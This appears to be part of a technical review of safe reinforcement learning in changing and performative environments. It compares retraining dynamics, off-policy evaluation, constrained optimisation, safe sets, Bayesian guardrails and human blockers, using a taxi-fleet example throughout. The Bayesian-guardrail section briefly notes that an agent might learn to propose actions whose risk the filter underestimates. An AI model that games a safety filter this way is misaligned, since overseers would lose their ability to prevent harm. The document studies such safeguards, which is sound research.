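In the taxi example, x = 60% is stable and x = 44% is optimal. An operator who looks only at current data has no reason to move away from 60%, because every other policy looks worse under current conditions.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (not the discount factor). Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the taxis, ε = b = 0.03, β = 20 (the penalty in minutes for each hard brake), and γ = 1, so εβ/γ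 is 0.6 and every round removes 40% of the remaining distance.

If b is above 5%, the condition fails. With b = 6%, the fleet goes from 10% of junctions to 84%, then to none, and then alternates between 96% and none. This assumes that a few test crossings still reveal the low risk while the other taxis wait. In every second round the fleet causes about 57 hard brakes per 1,000 arrivals. More data would not stop the oscillation, because each estimate is accurate for the policy that the fleet is about to abandon. If the environment responds abruptly, there may be no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*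 (2026) repeats this limit.

Old data can help here, although they mislead an agent after an outside change. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that training on data from the last two deployments, rather than only the latest, can guarantee convergence even when the environment responds more strongly to the agent's decisions. In the example with b = 6%, a fleet that averages its last two measured harm rates stops oscillating and settles at about 44% of junctions. Averaging therefore makes the fleet reach the stable policy more reliably, but that policy is still far from the optimum of 28% for this b.

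Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point and an optimal point are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss changes with the data. This is reassuring if ε is very small. For the taxis, L is 20 and the bound is 1.2, which is no help because the share must lie between 0 and 1 anyway. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst choice available, even where retraining converges. One example is the loss θ²/2 − θz, where z responds to the model and averages 0.8θ. Each round of retraining sets θ to 0.8 times its previous value, so θ shrinks to zero. But once z has responded, the average loss is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero.

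### From single predictions to policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these definitions to an agent whose policy changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. It shows that stable and optimal policies can differ even with a single state. Suppose the agent chooses action A with probability θ and action B otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for A and ½ + εθ for B. Always choosing B is stable and gives a reward of ½ per step. Choosing A a quarter of the time gives an average reward of ½ + ε/8, because occasionally choosing A, the worse action, raises the reward for B.

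With many states, a new policy also changes which situations the agent encounters, and the agent can collect data only by following its current policy. Mandal and colleagues handle this by optimising how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, instead of optimising the policy directly. They add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit frequencies, which discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. This makes the policy react less sharply to new data. If the rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the visit frequencies, with sensitivities ε_r and ε_p, repeated optimisation converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem whenever

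λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states and γ is again the discount factor. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ must exceed 60 million. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, the penalty would then be at least 15 million whatever the agent did, while its total discounted reward could not exceed 10. In this case, the guarantee holds only for an agent that practically ignores its reward.

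Much smaller penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a small grid, where one agent steered towards a goal and other agents could overrule its moves but lost reward for doing so. With a penalty of λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents adjusted smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when they adjusted abruptly. When the first agent had to learn their response from sampled trips, more trips brought it closer to the stable policy. The experiments measured convergence, but a policy that has converged may still be harmful.

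Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the definitions to problems where rewards are linear functions of features of the state and action, which helps when there are too many states to list. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) states that algorithms that reach the optimum need further regularity conditions, such as a strong enough penalty term.

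Mandal studies what an agent can achieve without assuming that the environment responds smoothly, since competitors may react abruptly to a small change in policy. He lets the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. Earlier work showed that such mixtures make stability achievable for single predictions without any smoothness assumption. In reinforcement learning, they guarantee only a weaker property, local stability, which Mandal's algorithm approaches at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds.

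Local stability compares actions only in the states that the current policies visit, with the agent continuing as before afterwards. Suppose the taxis never use the ring road and would drive badly on it. Turning onto it then looks like a mistake, even if a policy that also drove well there would be much better. Global stability also requires that no such policy would do better. Mandal constructs an environment in which the agent can reach local stability exactly, but every mixture of policies falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

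If the transition probabilities vary between policies by at most ε_P, his algorithm's remaining gap to global stability is at most of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. He also proves that no algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories can guarantee a gap below the order of γε_P/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, these expressions are 9 and 0.09, out of a possible total reward of 10, so the smallest gap an algorithm can guarantee could lie anywhere in a wide range. The theory also assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for each episode and not to the mixture as a whole. This doesn't fit the taxis well, because other drivers would get used to the fleet's average behaviour.

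### Evaluating a policy before it changes the environment

Before a fleet adopts a new policy, its operator wants to know how well the policy will do once the environment has responded. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data collected under other policies. The usual methods assume that the environment is fixed or, at most, that it changes in ways the agent's actions don't affect. Chandak and colleagues propose OPEN, a method that predicts a policy's total reward over a number of future episodes when the policy's own actions also change the environment.

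OPEN first estimates the reward the new policy would have received in each past episode. It weights the recorded reward by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. If the toy robot ran on 20% of days under the old policy and would run on 80% under the new one, a day of running gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a day of walking gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

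These estimates still describe an environment worn down mostly by walking. To predict the decline under the new policy, OPEN applies each day's weight again when it relates that day's performance to the next day's. A pair of consecutive days on which the robot ran therefore counts 16 times. The method then fits a rule for how performance changes from one episode to the next, and applies it repeatedly to forecast future performance.

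Because the estimates are noisy, ordinary regression would understate the link between one day and the next. If the noise is as large as the true performance, in terms of their average squares, the fitted slope is only half the correct one. OPEN therefore first predicts each day's performance from earlier days and uses this smoother value in the regression. Chandak and colleagues prove that the fitted rule approaches the correct one as data accumulate, if the relationships are linear and three assumptions hold:

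- The way performance changes follows a fixed rule that depends only on past performance and the policy in use.
- The old policies took every action that the new policy would take, and often enough that the weights stay bounded.
- Performance estimates for consecutive episodes are correlated.

They tested OPEN on the toy robot and three other simulations. In one, a car lost engine power in proportion to how fast it had driven. In another, a diabetic patient's metabolism shifted back and forth regardless of treatment. In the third, four air ambulances served 34 zones of a conflict region, where the number of urgent calls varied and heavy use made the ambulances slower. Each method was given 2,000 episodes under the old policy and had to predict the new policy's performance over the next 200.

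A method that ignored change made larger errors the faster the environment changed. A method designed for passive change had smaller errors, and OPEN's were often smaller still, even for the diabetic patient, where the change was purely passive. When change was fast, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied widely. For the toy robot, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once the new policy was run more often.

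The old policies in these tests had already tried the relevant actions fairly often, and the episodes contained few enough decisions for the weights to be usable. But suppose a fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day, 100 of them assertive, and its operator wants to evaluate a policy that crosses assertively 90% of the time. Each assertive crossing gets a weight of 9 and each wait a weight of 1/9, which multiply to 9 to the power of −800 over a typical day. No recorded day is similar enough to a day under the new policy to be informative.

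OPEN also gives a single prediction without a margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it as is in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They describe a motor that wears out without affecting performance until it breaks, so past performance can't be used to predict the failure.

### Measuring the response in stages

There is less evidence about how strong such responses are outside simulations. Mandal and colleagues cite repeated observations that recommender systems change who uses a platform and how people use it, but they mention only as a possibility that pedestrians and drivers change their behaviour around autonomous vehicles. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), which draws on systems built at Adobe, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues describe recommendation fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to advertisements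 and promotional emails they see too often. They also point out that a theme park could overcrowd its attractions by recommending the same route to everyone. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records to study loan pricing, but had to model how applicants would respond. These examples make active change plausible in many areas, but they do not provide a value of b for a taxi fleet.

The operator may not need one in advance. If b were 0.1%, retraining would settle at 94% of junctions instead of the optimal 92%, and the fleet would lose less than 0.1% of its net time saving. For stronger responses, the operator can raise x in stages and measure the harm rate at each. Two accurate measurements are enough to calculate a, b and the optimal x if the response is a straight line. Repeated retraining doesn't make this calculation possible, because it keeps only the latest harm rate, without a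 record of the policy that produced it.

Small steps limit the harm from each crossing, but they make the response harder to measure. Suppose the operator wants to estimate b with a standard deviation of one third of its value. If x rises from 10% to 20%, the operator needs about 12,900 assertive crossings at each level, with about 168 hard brakes in total. If x rises from 10% to 50%, the operator needs only about 1,360 crossings at each level, with about 30 hard brakes in total. The larger step is better on average if b is 3%, but the operator doesn't know b beforehand, and a much larger b would make that step dangerous. Counting near misses would reduce the harm here too.

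A staged deployment can also miss how other drivers respond. If they take 90 days to make half of their adjustment, a two-week trial shows only about a tenth of the eventual increase in risk. Drivers might not respond until they meet assertive taxis often, so a small trial would look safe however long it ran. If winter starts during the trial, the operator needs a similar city with an unchanged policy for comparison, to separate the effect of the taxis from that of the ice.

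Staged deployment also assumes that the operator can undo a bad step. The theory of performative prediction makes the same assumption, because in it a given model always produces the same distribution of data, whatever came before. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows the environment to respond over several rounds, but still assumes that under a constant policy the environment approaches the same limit wherever it started. But worn motors do not recover when the robot goes back to walking, and drivers who have learned to close gaps may keep doing so after the taxis become cautious again. Before raising x beyond an early stage, the operator can test for such lasting changes by lowering x again and checking whether the harm rate returns to its old value.

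## Choosing safe actions with an uncertain model

Raising the share of assertive crossings in stages limits the harm from any one wrong step, but the operator still has to decide how much evidence to require before each step. An agent with an uncertain model has the same problem at every decision, so it needs a rule for choosing actions based on its estimates and their uncertainty. Researchers have proposed several such rules for changing environments, each with a guarantee that depends on an assumption about how the environment changes.

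### Testing a policy before adopting it

An operator can keep a policy that people already trust and replace it only when the evidence favours another. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) defines safety as a probability of at least 1 − α that the policy in use will perform at least as well as the trusted one in a chosen future episode. The trusted policy could be a doctor's initial prescription.

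Their algorithm, SPIN, splits its records into two parts, one to search for a candidate policy and the other to test it. The test needs separate records because the search compares so many policies that one will look good by luck. For each policy, SPIN estimates how well it would have done in every past episode, using weights like those in OPEN. It then fits a smooth curve through the estimates and extends it into the future. The candidate is the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound. SPIN adopts it only if this lower bound, recalculated from the test records, is above the upper bound for the trusted policy, whose future performance is also uncertain.

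SPIN computes the bounds with the wild bootstrap. The environment produces only one history, so SPIN generates others that could have happened. It measures the gap between each past estimate and the fitted curve, reverses the sign of each gap with probability ½, adds the gaps back to the curve, and makes a new forecast. With k episodes it can generate up to 2ᵏ histories, and the spread of their forecasts shows how far chance could have moved the original forecast. Each gap keeps its size and its place in time, so the generated histories are noisy in the same periods as the real one.

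Chandak and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals approach the right coverage as the number of episodes goes to infinity. They assume that a fixed set of waves can describe every policy's performance over time, that all change is passive, and that past policies gave every action some minimum probability.

They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system, in which a user's interests changed with the seasons, and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the patient's sensitivity to insulin varied. The target was a failure rate of at most 5%. These are the shares of cases in the recommender system in which the policy in use was worse than the trusted one:

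| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Similar test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded the target when change was faster. The wild bootstrap gives no guarantee for a limited number of episodes, and SPIN reuses test records in later tests to save data. The method that assumed no change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change made its estimates so noisy that it rarely had enough evidence to switch, so it usually kept the trusted policy. It also improved less on the trusted policy than SPIN did whenever the environment changed. In the diabetes simulator, the two methods improved on the trusted policy by similar amounts, but only SPIN's failure rate stayed near the target.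 This was true even though performance there doesn't always follow the kind of curve SPIN assumes.

The test takes time, however. Suppose a fleet wants to switch from a policy with a constant 2% risk of a hard brake per crossing to one with a constant 1% risk. With α at 5%, the two intervals typically stop overlapping only after about 2,200 crossings under each policy, which cause about 66 hard brakes in total. A sudden freeze also breaks the assumption of a smooth curve, and Chandak and colleagues warn that SPIN's safety is not guaranteed after such jumps.

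The definition of safety is also a problem, because the trusted policy can itself become dangerous. In the earlier cold spell, the taxis' old policy caused about 32 hard brakes per 1,000 arrivals, more than three times the limit. If performance is measured by hard brakes, SPIN would count a policy that caused 31 as safe. When no candidate passes, SPIN keeps the old policy, however much harm that policy now does.

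### Limiting the total violation

An absolute limit on harm avoids this problem. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, consider an agent that must earn as much reward as possible while keeping a measure of safety above a required level. Rewards, safety and transition probabilities may all change between episodes, within known variation budgets. The algorithm combines the two goals in one expression:

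V_r + μ(V_g − b)

V_r is the expected total reward in an episode, V_g is the expected total on the safety measure, and b is the level that V_g must reach. The multiplier μ sets how much weight safety gets relative to reward. After each episode, the algorithm raises μ if V_g is below b and otherwise lowers it. The policy then shifts towards actions for which future reward plus μ times future safety is high. If the road freezes, μ starts to rise only after the estimate of V_g has fallen below b, and by then the taxis have already crossed on ice.

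At regular intervals, the algorithm discards old data from its estimates, as in the restarts described earlier. On a separate schedule, it resets its policy so that every action is equally likely. This keeps the policy from staying too close to one that suited old conditions, but it can be dangerous. After a reset, a taxi with two options would cross at once in half of all arrivals. In the cold spell, this would cause 36 hard brakes per 1,000 arrivals, more than the old policy caused.

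Ding and Lavaei prove their results under either of two conditions. The first is that some policy satisfies the constraint by a known margin in every episode. For M episodes and a finite number of states and actions, both the dynamic regret and the total violation then grow at most in proportion to M^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem and the amount of change. The second is that the agent knows how much the safety measure and the transition probabilities can vary between policy resets. The agent can then achieve either a regret of order M^(2/3) with a violation of order M^(5/6), or order M^(3/4) for both. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues published model-free algorithms for the same kind of problem in 2023.

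The average violation per episode therefore approaches zero if the amount of change grows slowly enough, but it matters how Ding and Lavaei define the total:

total violation = max(0, Σₘ (bₘ − V_g,ₘ))

The sum includes negative terms, so an episode that is safer than required offsets one that is less safe. For example, suppose a taxi fleet has a limit of 10 hard brakes per 1,000 arrivals. For 8,000 arrivals, its taxis always wait and cause 16 hard brakes, 64 fewer than the limit allows. During a cold spell, they then cross without waiting in 1,000 arrivals and cause 70, seven times the limit. The fleet has caused 86 hard brakes and was allowed 90, so the total violation is zero.

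Ding and Lavaei justify their definition with the examples of supply chains and energy systems, where supply has to match demand in the long run. This is reasonable if a surplus can make up for a shortage, but a later period without accidents doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt. They also point out that an agent can't satisfy a changing constraint in every episode if it doesn't know in advance how the constraint will change.

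Counting only the unsafe episodes would solve just part of the problem, because the bound would still not limit when violations occur. For a million episodes, M^(2/3) is 10,000. A bound of that size allows an average violation of 0.01 per episode, but all 10,000 units could occur shortly after a few changes, when violations are most likely. If the environment changes by more than the variation budget, the algorithm resets too rarely and the bound no longer applies.

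### Planning for the worst reachable environment

An agent that knows how fast its environment can change can prepare before the harm occurs. Lecarpentier and Rachelson proposed a method for this in 2019. According to Tomashevskiy's survey, they assume Lipschitz continuity of rewards and transition probabilities, and their algorithm selects the best of the possible worst cases. For a policy π and an environment m, this amounts to choosing

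the π that maximises minₘ V(π, m)

where V(π, m) is the expected total reward and m ranges over every environment that the current one could turn into within the limit. If the agent's current model is correct and the environment respects the limit, the agent's expected reward can't fall below this worst case.

For example, crossing a junction at once might have led to a hard brake 2% of the time when the fleet last measured it. The risk can change by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, and the operator again counts each hard brake as 20 lost minutes. For simplicity, we assume that waiting is harmless. At first, crossing at once is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.4 minutes. After 300 days without new measurements, the risk could be as high as 5%, and at that risk crossing at once must save more than one minute to be worthwhile. If it never saves that much, the taxis always wait, even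 though the actual risk may still be 2%.

Uncertainty grows much faster when an action affects many later steps. Chandak and colleagues calculate how much a policy's expected total reward can change from one episode to the next:

L = γR·ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ)

Rewards lie between −R and R, ε_R limits how much the expected reward for any state and action can change from one episode to the next, and ε_P limits the summed changes in its transition probabilities. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and no change in rewards, L, the bound on the change in performance per episode, is 9.9. The total discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100, so after about 20 episodes the bound no longer rules out any value. There is an environment in which performance changes by exactly L, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. SPIN therefore assumes that performance itself changes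 smoothly.

Worst-case planning is very cautious because it assumes that the environment always changes in the most harmful direction. That assumption may fit competitors, but it doesn't fit the weather. Yet the plan may not be cautious enough. If ice raises the risk from 2% to 7% overnight, the actual risk is far above the agent's worst case of 2.01%.

### Known-safe sets and how they shrink

Engineers often want to separate the pursuit of reward from the enforcement of safety. A safety filter, or shield, checks each action that the agent proposes and replaces those it judges unsafe. The agent can then learn by any method, but the filter needs its own evidence about which actions are safe. (The next section covers filters that learn from a person's decisions.)

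SafeOpt is a well-known method for collecting such evidence. It starts with a few settings known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to calculate a confidence interval for the safety of each setting. It tries only settings that it can certify as safe, and each result may allow it to certify more. If the environment never changes, a certified setting remains safe.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adapts this method to changing environments in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. At each step, the algorithm widens every old interval by the most that the true value could have changed. It then keeps only the part of the interval that also agrees with the latest Gaussian process. A setting x′ is certified if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies

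l(x) − Lₓ·d(x, x′) − Lₜ ≥ 0

Here l(x) is the lower bound on the safety of x, d(x, x′) is the distance between the settings, Lₓ limits how fast safety varies with that distance, and Lₜ limits how much safety can change in one time step. If there are several safety constraints, a setting must pass this test for each of them. The algorithm tries the setting with the greatest uncertainty among the certified settings that might be the best or might help to certify others. If no setting passes, it stops.

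Consider a fleet that tests how fast its taxis can safely approach a stop line. Safety is the distance left between the stopped taxi and the line. The road can change this distance by at most 0.5 metres a day, and a difference of 1 km/h in speed can change it by at most 0.3 metres. If the fleet collects no new data and the Gaussian process gives no tighter bounds, the safe set shrinks as follows:

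| Approach speed | Lower bound on the distance left, day 0 | Last day with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1 m | 1 |
| 30 km/h | 3 m | 5 |
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 11 |
| 10 km/h | 8 m | 15 |

On day 16 the set is empty, so the fleet can no longer show that any speed is safe. This happens even if the road hasn't changed and the taxis are no more dangerous than before.

Regular testing prevents this only if it is frequent enough. If the fleet tests one speed a day and takes the four in turn, 40 km/h loses its certificate on day 2, two days before its next test, and the rule then forbids that test. Results at 30 km/h could restore the certificate only if their lower bound were at least 3.5 metres, and even a fresh test gives a bound of just 3 metres. The fleet therefore cannot use 40 km/h again unless the road improves or somebody authorises a test outside the rule, for example on a closed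 track.

TVSafeOpt can stop when its safe set is empty, but a taxi in traffic still has to do something. A practical filter therefore needs a fallback action that its designers are willing to use without a current certificate. A taxi might drive slowly and then stop at the roadside, for example. Designers choose a fallback by judging which risk is more acceptable, and they can be wrong, since a stationary taxi on an icy road may cause a collision.

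Setting Lₜ too low has the opposite effect. If unseen ice adds 13 metres overnight to the stopping distance from 30 km/h, a taxi with 3 metres to spare stops 10 metres past the line, even though its speed had a valid certificate the day before. The designers could allow for this by setting Lₜ to 13 metres a day, but then no speed in the table would ever be certified, and the taxis would have no permitted action.

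### A cautious bound over plausible hypotheses

A limit on the rate of change treats all changes within it as equally worth guarding against. Bayesian methods can instead weigh possible changes by their probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent with many theories of its environment, each with a prior probability that Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A filter, called a guardrail, can reject the action if this probability is too high.

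The simplest filter would average the theories' predictions, but the average can be too low when the correct theory has a low probability. Suppose the junction from the ice example is either dry or icy for a whole week. With a 10% probability of ice, the average risk of crossing at once is again 2%, but if the road is icy, the true risk is 11%. The highest risk predicted by any theory would be a valid bound if one of the theories is correct, but it would usually be useless, because with enough theories there is nearly always one that predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for theories that are both cautious and plausible.

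Their first result is for independent data, where each observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. The filter multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product as its bound. At the junction, the products are 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% for a dry road and 0.1 × 11% = 1.1% for ice, so the bound is 11%. If further data reduce the probability of ice to 5%, the dry theory has the larger product and the bound drops to 1%.

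Bengio and colleagues prove that after finitely many observations, this bound is never below the true probability of harm. This is because the probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, if its prior probability was above zero. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations, so it doesn't show when a fleet can start relying on the bound. It also doesn't apply to a changing environment, because the observations there come from different distributions.

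Their other result allows each observation to depend on everything that came before. The filter ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It uses the highest probability of harm among the kept theories as its bound. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every moment from the first observation on.

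The proof relies on the fact that data rarely make the theory that generated them much less probable. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability never increases on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior value, which is high enough for the filter to keep the theory.

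If 1,000 theories start out equally probable and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005. If the road is dry, the fleet needs roughly 120 immediate crossings to eliminate an icy theory that began with the same probability. But a filter that limits risk to 1% would block these crossings as long as its bound is 11%, so the fleet would never collect the evidence. This is the same deadlock as with an empty safe set. The fleet can resolve it by collecting evidence in a safer way. At the rates of wheel slip used earlier, about 16 ordinary stops are enough.

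In this version a theory can describe a whole history, including its changes, so the guarantee extends to changing environments if the true history has some prior probability. But protecting against sudden changes requires extreme caution. Suppose the road will freeze on one of the next 1,000 nights and the agent considers each night equally likely. Until tonight, a theory with a freeze tonight predicts the same data as one with a freeze next month, so no earlier data can eliminate it. If α is small enough to guarantee protection on the night of the real freeze, the filter also keeps the theory of a freeze tonight on every night before it, and its bound is always the risk on ice. A designer who leaves out theories with sudden changes gets a less cautious filter, but its bound can be far too low after one occurs, as the fixed-rate model's estimate was when the depot opened.

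Bengio and colleagues tested their filters in a game with ten options. An option that brought too high a reward exploded and ended the game, so seeking reward risked causing harm. The agent knew the rewards depended on one of 1,024 possible hidden codes, and each game lasted up to 25 steps. With α close to 0, as the guarantee requires, the filter rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The filter designed for independent data was also very cautious, although its assumptions did not hold in the game.

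Even a filter that knew the true hidden code allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. An operator therefore has to consider the length of the whole trip when setting the limit for each action. The hidden code never changed during a game, so the experiment did not test the filters in a changing environment.

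The method is also far from practical for large systems. The agent would have to compute the probabilities of a huge number of theories and search them for a cautious one before every action. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate these calculations. But they point out that the networks would make errors, and that an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the filter underestimates.

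### Filters that adapt to changing conditions

Much simpler filters can adjust their limits as conditions change. Four preprints from 2026, all by the same author, test such filters in highway-env, a driving simulator.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns a limit on the total cost of a trip into a limit for each action. The filter, CPSS, allows an action at step t only if its cost is at most

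τₜ = g·(B − Cₜ)/(T − t)

where B is the budget for the trip, Cₜ is the cost so far and T is the number of steps. The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. With g = 1 and a budget of 2 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.02. If the trip has used 1.5 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.01. An agent that never spends more than an equal share of what remains can't exceed the budget. But the filter has to know each action's cost in advance, and there must always be an action within the limit.

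*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, which combines a similar budget with minimum distances and maximum closing speeds that depend on current and forecast traffic. LILAC+ becomes stricter when it forecasts a change faster than those the agent has recently coped with. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies this last mechanism by itself in a method called ASASC-NS, which compares the size of the forecast change with the sizes of changes after which the agent returned to safe behaviour during training.

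*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents FC-Goal, which filters a car's actions for safety. It estimates the current traffic conditions from the first few transitions of an episode, forecasts the conditions of later episodes, and uses conformal prediction to put a margin of error around the forecast. The filter then simulates possible sequences of actions and accepts only those that keep a safe distance under all the sampled conditions within that margin. If no sequence passes, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

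These are the main results:

| Method and measure | No constraint | Fixed constraint | Adaptive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILAC+, violations per evaluation | 165.10 | 4.76 | 1.55 |
| FC-Goal, collision rate | 17.52% | 6.72% | 0.21% |
| CPSS, collision rate, average of four tasks | 8.22% | not tested | 0.69% |
| ASASC-NS, violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change | 6.9% | not tested | 4.4% |

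The comparisons with a fixed constraint are the most informative, because almost any filter should do better than none. In the LILAC+ experiment, the fixed constraint prevented 97% of the violations. The adaptive version prevented about two thirds of the rest, but received 8% less reward than the fixed one. Its average distance from other cars was slightly smaller, so the improvement didn't come simply from staying further away. But its detector read the current conditions directly from the simulator. A taxi fleet would have to infer them from its own data, with the errors and delays described earlier.

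The FC-Goal experiment also compared intermediate versions. A constraint that depended only on current conditions had a collision rate of 2.74%. Adding forecasts reduced it to 2.03%, and adding the margin of error around the forecast reduced it to 0.21%. Most of the reduction from 2.74% therefore came from allowing for uncertainty. It is unclear how much foresight contributed, because conditions never changed within an episode, yet the filter checked the car's position a few time steps ahead against conditions forecast for the same number of episodes ahead. The forecasts may have helped mainly by making the filter consider a wider range of conditions.

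Repeated values in the published results suggest copying errors, so the reported 92% reduction in collisions needs independent confirmation. Averaging FC-Goal's detailed results for its main merging task gives collision rates of 11.76% without the filter and 0.34% with it. The summary table lists those same values for highway driving, and gives 14.76% and 1.88% for merging. In the CPSS preprint, the unfiltered agent has collision rates of 12.31% and 19.92% in two merging conditions, and its minimum distances in those conditions are also 12.31 and 19.92. Nearly all the standard deviations also repeat across tables for different measures.

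The ASASC-NS experiment can't show what happens just after a change, because conditions changed with probability ½ at every time step. Each period of 1,000 steps therefore contained about 500 further changes. The filter alone did better than the full method on two of the three safety measures, including the worst burst of violations (3.4% against 5.4%). The preprint does not report how well the agents performed their driving task overall.

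None of the four methods has been tested on a real vehicle, and the experiments don't compare them with other researchers' safe learning algorithms. FC-Goal was tested with three random seeds, and LILAC+ and ASASC-NS with ten. These results support further tests of adaptive limits, but they don't show that such limits would remain safe in conditions the designers hadn't simulated. Tomashevskiy states that LILAC+ can't guarantee safety if its forecasts are wrong, or if there is no allowed action and no workable fallback.

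The five decision rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Assumption about change | Guarantee | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before updating | Smooth, and independent of the agent's actions | With enough data, a limited probability of using a policy worse than the trusted one | The agent may adopt a worse policy |
| Constrained optimisation | Known limit on total change | Total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes | The agent adapts too slowly and the bound no longer applies |
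| Worst-case planning | Known limit on the rate of change | Expected reward no lower than the calculated worst case | The plan ignores the actual conditions |
| Known-safe set | Known limit on the rate of change | Every certified action is safe if the intervals are valid | The filter allows unsafe actions |
| Cautious bound for dependent data | The true history has some prior probability | With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk never exceeds the bound | The bound may be too low |

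## Training with a human who blocks dangerous actions

Each of these rules can fail when the environment changes in a way its designers didn't allow for. A person watching the agent may still notice that the road has frozen and stop the taxi. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested how well this safeguard works during training. They wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as the result of any action that the overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances. For example, the agent may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

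Their scheme works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The overseer checks the proposal. If it is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
3. The system stores every pair (s, a) with a label that records whether the overseer blocked it.
4. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these labels to imitate the overseer.
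5. Once the Blocker does well on labels held back from its training, the overseer leaves and the Blocker checks every action from then on.

The Blocker is a safety filter that learns from a person's decisions instead of from a model of the environment. It scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. The researchers can start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then raise it until the agent can learn the task. They accept some needless blocks because failing to block a catastrophic action is much worse.

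### Results in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose events in video games to treat as catastrophes, since losing a game does no real harm. In Pong, the agent's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent could not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it could not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for 4.5 hours while the games ran slowly. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

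Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

For comparison, the researchers also trained agents whose dangerous actions they blocked only during the initial period of oversight. After that, they penalized each catastrophe instead of preventing it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain, so causing a catastrophe always left the agent worse off. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

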